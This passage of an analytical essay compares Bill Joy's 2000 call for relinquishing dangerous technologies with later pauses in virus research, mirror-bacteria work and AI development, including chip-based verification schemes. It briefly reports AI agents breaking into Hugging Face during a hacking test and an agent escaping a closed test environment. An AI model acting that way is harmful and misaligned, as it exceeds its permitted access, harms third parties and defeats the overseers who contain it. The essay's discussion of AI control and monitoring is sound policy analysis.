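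*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* recounts that influenza researchers announced a voluntary moratorium in January 2012. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* attributes it to a group of 40 scientists and says it lasted a year. The researchers gave up only one kind of experiment. The knowledge still became public, because the board reversed its advice on revised versions of the papers and the journals published them in full later in 2012.

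The American government began a longer pause in October 2014. It withheld new funding from experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, and asked other laboratories to stop voluntarily. The decision halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later allowed ten to continue. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a review for such proposals. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous research of this type until officials had written stricter rules.

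The pause applied to research the government funded, apart from the exceptions the government made, but it could not bind foreign governments or private funders. It worked to the extent it did because these laboratories depended on public grants. The National Institutes of Health had paid for both bird flu studies, and government scientists had helped to reconstruct the 1918 virus. Joy had expected companies to do almost all the dangerous work, in which case governments could not have controlled it by withholding funding.

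### Mirror life

The clearest recent case of relinquishment concerns hypothetical organisms called mirror bacteria. Many molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to respond to reversed ones. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. It could then spread widely through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought making one was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay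 for it, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

Mirror-image bacteria would resemble the artificial "bacteria" Drexler imagined in 1986, and they would break the Foresight guidelines' central rule against replicators that can live in nature. The evidence for this danger is better than it was for gray goo, which required a machine that may be impossible. Bacteria already exist, and chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins.

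Some of the signatories had a stake in the research. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, the article's lead author, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped, as Joy had hoped scientists would. She did so without inspectors or a treaty. But the signatories gave up only the living organism. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly and they might make long-lasting drugs.

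Scientists discussed the proposal further at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025 but struggled to agree on where to set the limit. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make useful drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The biochemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued against stopping work on mirror-image molecules. Joy's rule about verification applies here too, because inspectors would find it hard to tell a drug project from the early stages of a forbidden one.

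No laboratory had announced a mirror organism by late 2026. The restraint has held so far, but it has been easy to keep because nobody yet knows how to make such an organism, and no obvious product requires one rather than mirror molecules alone. Restraint will be harder if the remaining steps become cheap.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI, which Joy counted as part of robotics, has come closest to his timetable. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on tasks that skilled people have also done. A model's "time horizon" is how long those people took on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

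In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's latest evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's original plot had shown that the length of tasks leading models could complete was doubling every four months, an eightfold increase in a year. The update added tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update showed that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

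The models do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tidy tests may exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to treating a time horizon as a measure of independent office work, though it casts less doubt on the direction of change.

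Joy thought that once an intelligent robot existed, it would be only "a small step" to a robot species that could make improved copies of itself. The nearest thing so far is AI that helps to develop better AI, which METR examined in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The estimate has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

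This is still some way from a robot species. People own the companies, and the models depend on chips, power stations and data centres that people build and maintain. METR's tasks also do not require a body. Moravec had expected robots to master movement first and reasoning last, but reasoning has advanced furthest in software that does not have to move.

An incident in July 2026 bears more directly on Joy's fear of losing control. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR later investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated.

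The incident fits Joy's general warning about unintended consequences, since OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills and the test led to a real break-in at another company. Nothing suggests that the agents were competing with humans for resources, as in Moravec's scenario. The incident also undermines Joy's reassurance that runaway copying in a computer network could at worst disable a machine or bring the network down. AI agents can also break into another company's systems, and they do not need to copy themselves to do it.

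METR's measurements are also relevant to gradual dependence on AI. If AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the company could not stop using it without falling behind its rivals. The passage Joy quoted from Kaczynski describes dependence beginning in much the same way.

### Which of Joy's premises have held up?

Joy's claim that knowledge alone would be enough for mass destruction has gained some support in biology, because genomes are freely available and laboratory methods have spread. But the claim leaves out what Fauci and Gerberding call "the will and means". A would-be attacker still needs skill, equipment and practice, which may be one reason why no engineered plague is known to have killed large numbers of people.

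Joy's premise that dangerous technologies would need only small-scale work was wrong in an important respect for AI. Training a leading model takes huge data centres and scarce chips, so only a few companies can do it. This makes AI more like the nuclear technology of 1945, but the resemblance ends once the model is trained, because people can copy the file. AI could also make Joy's premise more accurate for biology if it gave unskilled people the expertise they now lack.

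Joy's emphasis on self-replication suits living things, as the spread of Covid-19 and the warning about mirror bacteria show, but it has been a poor guide to nanotechnology and robotics. Nobody has built the self-replicating nanomachines he feared, and AI has become powerful without reproducing.

Joy's account of commercial momentum has gained the most support, but only for AI. Companies are competing to develop and profit from it, and each improvement looks sensible to the company that makes it. Assemblers never offered early profits, so they never gained that momentum. In virus research, governments paid for the experiments that caused the most alarm and were able to suspend them.

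The premise that defences would come too late, or be as dangerous as the threat, has become less convincing in biology. Vaccines against Covid-19 arrived within a year and were far less dangerous than the disease. But Joy was right that a year is a long time when a replicator is spreading. A deadlier virus could have done far more damage before the vaccines were ready.

The record also counts against More's view that people will not give up promising research. Flu researchers stopped for a year, and Adamala abandoned her own project. But in each case the group was small, the forbidden work was narrow and the loss was modest, so we can't infer whether thousands of people would give up something as profitable as AI.

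If governments had banned all nanotechnology in 2000, as the ETC Group later wanted, they would have blocked useful work on materials and medicine to prevent a predicted danger that has still not appeared. Freitas's narrower moratorium, on foraging replicators, would have blocked almost nothing, because nobody could build one.

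## How does the exchange compare with the debate over pausing AI?

A halt to AI would interrupt far more work than Freitas's moratorium on foraging replicators, because companies are already building and selling the technology. The proposal for a halt has also won more support than relinquishment did in 2000. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in 2023, and by late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were asking governments to limit what their own companies could do.

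### What would each proposal stop?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the letter in March 2023. Its signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the companies would not agree to a "public and verifiable" pause, according to Reason (2023), which opposed the idea. The companies did not pause, and governments did not impose a moratorium. Six months later, The Guardian (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, had not expected it to stop the companies and blamed a "race to the bottom" among them.

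In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The consensus condition puts the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread version of the precautionary principle does. The buy-in condition requires the public consent that More's defence of risk-taking left out. The motion in Tegmark's later debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball repeated both conditions (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*).

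In *Pause AI Development NOW*, the American senator Bernie Sanders (2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which he wanted the United States to work to prevent everywhere. Later that September, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, a new cabinet-level department would police the industry. The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objected that existing AI might have those traits. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

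The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a regulator block dangerous models. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length would grow about 32-fold before the measures began.

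The industry's own appeals came mostly on 30 November 2026. There was no joint statement. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, collected four separate ones:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing a law with risk assessments, audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next.
- Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.
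- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control.
- Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation".

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The companies, or governments if they refused |
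| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, its listed precursors and, for a time, advanced AI development | The ban on superintelligence is permanent | A new US department |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Models the government finds dangerous, and growth above any speed limit it sets | Open-ended | A US regulator with evaluators inside companies |
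| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a new model to develop its successor, and any training or release the government blocks | 60 to 90 days for each model | Government, under a new law |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | Until a developer demonstrates the safeguards | Not specified |

Amodei's wait would slow development most when AI had already made it fast. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop a model with help from the previous one, and cannot begin during the wait. A 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to 210 days and cuts progress to 57 percent of its former speed. If AI shortened development to 30 days, the same wait would cut progress to a quarter of its speed without the wait. A company could complete only about four generations a year, however fast the work became, but the rule would not limit how much better each generation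 could be.

None of these proposals would end all work on AI, so each is closer to fine-grained relinquishment than to the broad kind that Joy's critics thought he wanted. But they differ greatly in how much they would restrict. The proposed 2023 pause would have ruled out a model slightly better than GPT-4, while Altman and Brockman's proposal might allow much more capable ones.

### Rivals who will not stop

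Kurzweil, who had worked at Google since 2012, explained in a short letter in April 2023 why he had not signed the call for a pause. He called the criterion "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He also thought that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not, and he did not want to delay research in medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed that people could address the signatories' worries "in a more tailored way". These reasons closely follow his reply to Joy. But he did not name any kind of AI that nobody should build, though in 2000 he had named two such kinds of machine.

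Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. More used the same argument against Joy in the Extropy Institute essay of 2000, and concluded that open societies should go faster. Amodei concludes that they should slow down and use their advantages to keep rivals behind, which works only while they have a lead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the American lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chips to help protect it.

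In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies described the same problem in *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, because the world did not yet have them, but they did not ask for a pause itself.

Competitive pressure has not prevented every halt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a closed test environment. Altman and Brockman said this came "at a real competitive cost". VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks. These halts contradict the claim that no competitor will ever stop, but they were brief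 and each company set its own terms.

Voluntary agreement has achieved less across the industry. Amodei first called for slower progress on 12 September 2026, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December their leaders were asking for a new law, but none had passed.

Other critics worry about the people who would enforce a halt. In Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks*, Mark Miller, a senior fellow at the Foresight Institute, argues that a pause would make a "singleton" more likely, here meaning one superintelligence that dominates the world, which he regards as the greatest danger. A singleton could emerge if the enforcers kept the most powerful computers and later used them, much as Vinge feared in 2000 that police would keep the only assemblers. A treaty could also forbid the enforcers to train such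 systems, but someone would have to monitor their compliance.

### Lives lost to delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) makes the case against delay in personal terms. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. In 2000, the same hope of curing disease led More to conclude that relinquishment was appalling. Amodei treats it as a reason to build AI, but still wants to build it more slowly.

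How much a delay must achieve depends on its length. On the earlier assumption that AI would save 20 million lives a year, a six-month pause would lose 10 million. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the pause would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by

10,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.125 percentage points

A single 90-day wait would need to lower the risk by about 0.06 points. The losses from a permanent ban grow every year, unless the AI that remains legal can find the same cures. The proposal in the October 2025 statement would probably cause smaller losses than Sanders's bill, since it would leave ordinary medical AI alone and could end.

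More's views have changed little since 2000. In the online debate of January 2026, he argued that preventing the development of AI would require a global authoritarian regime, which would itself threaten human freedom on the largest scale, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He also doubted that many AIs with different origins and training would all turn against people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his main opponent, replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to humans, would be as dangerous as an AI with one. Yudkowsky thought the two sides differed in their predictions, not their values.

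One of More's predictions already looks wrong. He said large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, had done nothing truly novel. Ten months later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had found a new way to attack modern encryption.

More's case against a central regulator is stronger. In a comment on Wood's 2023 article, he opposed a "Department of AI", the kind of body that Sanders later proposed. He cited the American nuclear regulator as a classic example of harmful regulation. In December 2026, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking the kind of captured regulation that More feared. Sacks argued that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot afford audits and evaluators.

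The charge is a reason to exempt small developers from expensive rules, unless their models are also dangerous. It is a weaker objection to a limit on the largest training runs, which only rich companies can afford. Like More, Amodei wants developers to remain liable for the harm they cause, but he denies that liability alone is enough.

### Where would the limit be?

Kurzweil's proposed limit on nanotechnology was clear, at least on paper, because a machine either can copy itself in nature or cannot. Superintelligence has no such clear boundary. Yudkowsky argued in TIME in March 2023 that the important thresholds might not be obvious and that a laboratory could cross one without noticing. Joy had the same fear about the last step to uncontrolled replication. A workable rule therefore needs something people can measure before the danger appears.

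OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Suppose that a passage contains *N* words, and that the model gave the correct words the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ. Its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would score 1. Better models score lower, so a limit on intelligence would be a score that no model could go below.

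The score is easy to compute but could miss large gains in skills such as hacking or planning. Further training, or more time to work on a problem, can produce these gains without improving a model's prediction of ordinary text. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to violators. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

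In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman give a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", but they also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Until someone puts a number on those limits, nobody can tell whether they would ever stop a company.

### How Yudkowsky changed sides

Yudkowsky is the only prominent participant known to have moved from opposing relinquishment to demanding it. In 2001 he was working on "Friendly AI", a design for a superintelligence that would want to help people. He attacked Joy's proposal in Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on several grounds:

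- Joy kept writing that "we" must give up the technologies, but humanity was not united enough to make such a decision.
- Computers would keep improving during a ban, so AI would come within reach of countries that ignored it, then of small factions and finally of a lone hacker.
- A ban would give the lead to people who cared less about safety, and would end open research on making AI friendly.
- More computing power makes AI easier to build but does not make it easier to build safely, so waiting would not help.

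He suggested that anyone who thought the world could give up computing technology should first get it to give up nuclear weapons, as a test.

He put the argument into numbers on a mailing list, in Yudkowsky (2001), *Re: Keeping AI at bay*. Suppose that going ahead carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Relinquishment has a 1 percent chance of removing the risk entirely, but if it fails, secret projects raise the risk to 60 percent. The average risk under relinquishment is

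0.99 × 60 = 59.4 percent

which is almost three times as high as the risk of going ahead. Yudkowsky thought that Joy preferred relinquishment anyway because he could not accept any necessary risk. The numbers were only an illustration, and Joy had not estimated the chance of success.

Let *q* be the chance that relinquishment works. With Yudkowsky's other numbers, it is the better choice only if

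(1 − *q*) × 60 < 20

so *q* must be above two thirds. Now suppose that going ahead carries a 95 percent risk and a failed ban a 99 percent risk. The condition becomes

(1 − *q*) × 99 < 95

and a ban is the better choice if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of working. Someone can therefore keep the reasoning of 2001 and reach the opposite conclusion, simply by becoming much more pessimistic about AI.

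Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He had hoped for a design that its makers understood. Companies instead train "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody can read reliably, and he thinks any superintelligence made this way would kill everyone. Watching how people handled these systems also made him more pessimistic about whether they could safely use a transparent design.

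Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little, although he considered a six-month pause better than nothing. In TIME he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would track chips, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In the 2026 debate he imagined the United States and China, fearing AI more than nuclear war, bombing North Korean data centres with conventional weapons.

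His new position only partly answers the lone-hacker objection. In TIME he proposed a limit on computing power that would fall as methods improve, but governments would have to keep agreeing to lower it. His own test also remains unmet, since the world still has nuclear weapons. His best reply is that governments need not agree on everything if they share one overwhelming fear. That requires them to accept his estimate of the danger, which More and many others do not.

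### How could inspectors check a limit on AI?

In 2001 Yudkowsky also doubted that any law could both guarantee a friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. He contrasted this with the Foresight guidelines, under which an inspector could fairly easily check whether a replicator's blueprint was encrypted. His objection applies to a rule that requires companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards, but not to a limit on computing power, because inspectors would then check the size of a training run rather than the safety of the result.

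Joy's premise that knowledge would be enough is weakest here. Californian law counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a run of that size would need

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling and other equipment, these would use about 45 megawatts, as much as nearly 40,000 American homes. A government might hide such a site, but a small group could not easily buy the chips or the electricity.

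Chips are also easier to count than germs. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Governments could require a record of each chip from the factory onwards and make owners report sales and breakdowns.

A chip could also help prove where it is. It would answer a coded message from a trusted computer, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore had not gone to a distant country, provided nobody had extracted its secret key. The Chip Security Act, one of the three bills that Amodei supports, would require location checks of some kind on exported AI chips.

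Knowing where chips are does not show what they are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is working on. The record could be a short digital fingerprint that does not reveal the model itself.
2. The company keeps a log of every training run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the company to show which run produced each record.
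4. They repeat small parts of that run to check that the log is true.

Random checks can work well because a large run involves so many chips. Suppose that a company secretly uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden run, and that each of those chips holds evidence of it. If inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

In the earlier example, inspectors had only a 10 percent chance of visiting one hidden biological laboratory in ten years. But the calculation covers only chips that the inspectors know about, so it does not apply to an undeclared data centre, which they would have to find from missing chips, electricity use, satellite pictures or informants.

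Inspections of this kind would also be less intrusive than those Joy needed. Postrel had asked who could inspect every garage and basement, but a limit of 10²⁶ calculations wouldn't require anyone to do so. More's fear of a global authoritarian regime is therefore exaggerated if the limit is high, although it becomes more realistic as the limit falls. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should have more than about eight top chips without international monitoring. That rule would apply to many universities and small firms.

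### Cheaper training and open models

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker every year. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Four years contain six such halvings. If the trend continued, a model that now needs 32,000 chips would then need

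32,000 / 2⁶ = 500 chips

and less than a megawatt of electricity. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who took part in the January 2026 debate, made this point about treaties. Nuclear weapons require enormous enrichment plants, Stellar Moments reports him as arguing, but AI is becoming smaller and harder to monitor.

Governments could keep the limit effective by lowering it, but they would then have to inspect many more places. They could also try to stop the research that makes training cheaper. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, would limit training and ban some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify (Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). Such a ban goes beyond controlling equipment to limiting knowledge, as Joy originally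 proposed, and it would be difficult to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

Models that anyone can download create another gap. A limit on training does not affect models that already exist, and inspectors cannot recall a file once thousands of people have copied it. Anyone with a copy can modify it and combine it with other software, using far fewer chips than its training took. In 2025, such models were only 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, so their makers could make up most of the difference during a six-month pause that covered only the most advanced models.

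This also makes Sacks's distinction between big laboratories and small custom models less useful than it looks. Strict rules for small models would burden thousands of harmless businesses. Without any, someone could remove the safeguards from a powerful open model and the law would not cover them. The most important decision is whether a developer may publish such a model, because only a few companies make them and can still hold them back before release.

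Verification could therefore give a pause a better chance than Joy's scheme had, but mainly in the near future. It would work best if governments began while leading models still needed huge data centres and before anyone published a model that was too dangerous. Untracked chips that companies have already sold, smuggling and China's own chip production would remain problems.

### Keeping discoveries in cryptography secret

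Limits on chips would not have addressed a danger that emerged in late 2026, when AI began finding weaknesses in the encryption that protects private data. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are meant to protect privacy in the coming decades. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency group to review such incidents.

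Early in December the National Security Agency, which spies for the American government and protects its communications, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026).

In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They had told the government about the weaknesses, which they said were no immediate threat to the public.

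The companies' restrictions resemble what Joy and Kurzweil wanted for the 1918 influenza genome, because researchers continue their work but share the dangerous details only with people they trust. The agency's request is closer to relinquishing a line of research. The case also fits "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" better than AI training does, because a practical attack on a widely used code might need only a description and ordinary computers. The harm would be to secrets, money and infrastructure, far short of extinction.

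Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Some invented numbers show the force of this. If ten other teams each have a 1 percent chance a month of finding the same weakness, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is

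1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70 percent

Secrecy would then probably give defenders less than a year of extra time, and they would need to use it. They could learn from continued research which codes to replace and what to replace them with.

Goldwasser's argument is stronger for codes than it would be for germs. Engineers can replace a broken code, although doing so everywhere may take years, while nobody can redesign the human body to resist a new virus. But a spy who has stored encrypted messages can read them once the old code is broken, even if their owners have since changed codes. Early warning is therefore valuable, and careless publication is harmful. Both are reasons to limit publication of the details temporarily while research continues. A long pause would be harder to justify, especially at the request of an agency that might want to use the weaknesses itself.

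### Influence or resemblance?

Joy's essay influenced early arguments about pausing AI. In a mailing-list post of April 2001, Yudkowsky replied to Eugene Leitl, who thought Joy was "right on the money" and wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready". Leitl was already citing Joy to support something close to an AI pause, and Yudkowsky worked out his early objections to a ban in direct response to the essay.

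There is no good evidence that Joy later changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky attributes the change to black-box AI and how badly people handled it. The two men came to support similar remedies for different reasons. Joy worried most about knowledge that small groups could use, while Yudkowsky worries about what a superintelligence would do, whoever built it.

Bostrom links the two debates more indirectly. Joy and Bostrom discussed Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, and the 2023 letter cites Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. This doesn't show that Joy supplied any of Bostrom's ideas. The letter does not cite Joy's essay. It lists human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, risky virus research and eugenics as precedents for stopping dangerous technologies.

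Kurzweil and More provide another kind of continuity, because they applied their old views to a new case. Much of the remaining similarity probably doesn't come from the exchange of 2000. Anyone who proposes to stop a profitable technology will hear that rivals will continue and that patients will die waiting. Drexler had written about rivals and hidden laboratories 14 years before Joy's essay, so later writers need not have taken these points from the exchange.

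Joy does not seem to have taken a public position on the recent proposals. Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, compares the companies' appeals with earlier warnings, including Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons and Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, but does not mention Joy. Dobie finds the new appeals unusual because people who create a threat rarely ask others to stop them. Joy came close to doing so in 2000, when he was chief scientist of a computer company, but he was not building the robots or assemblers he feared.
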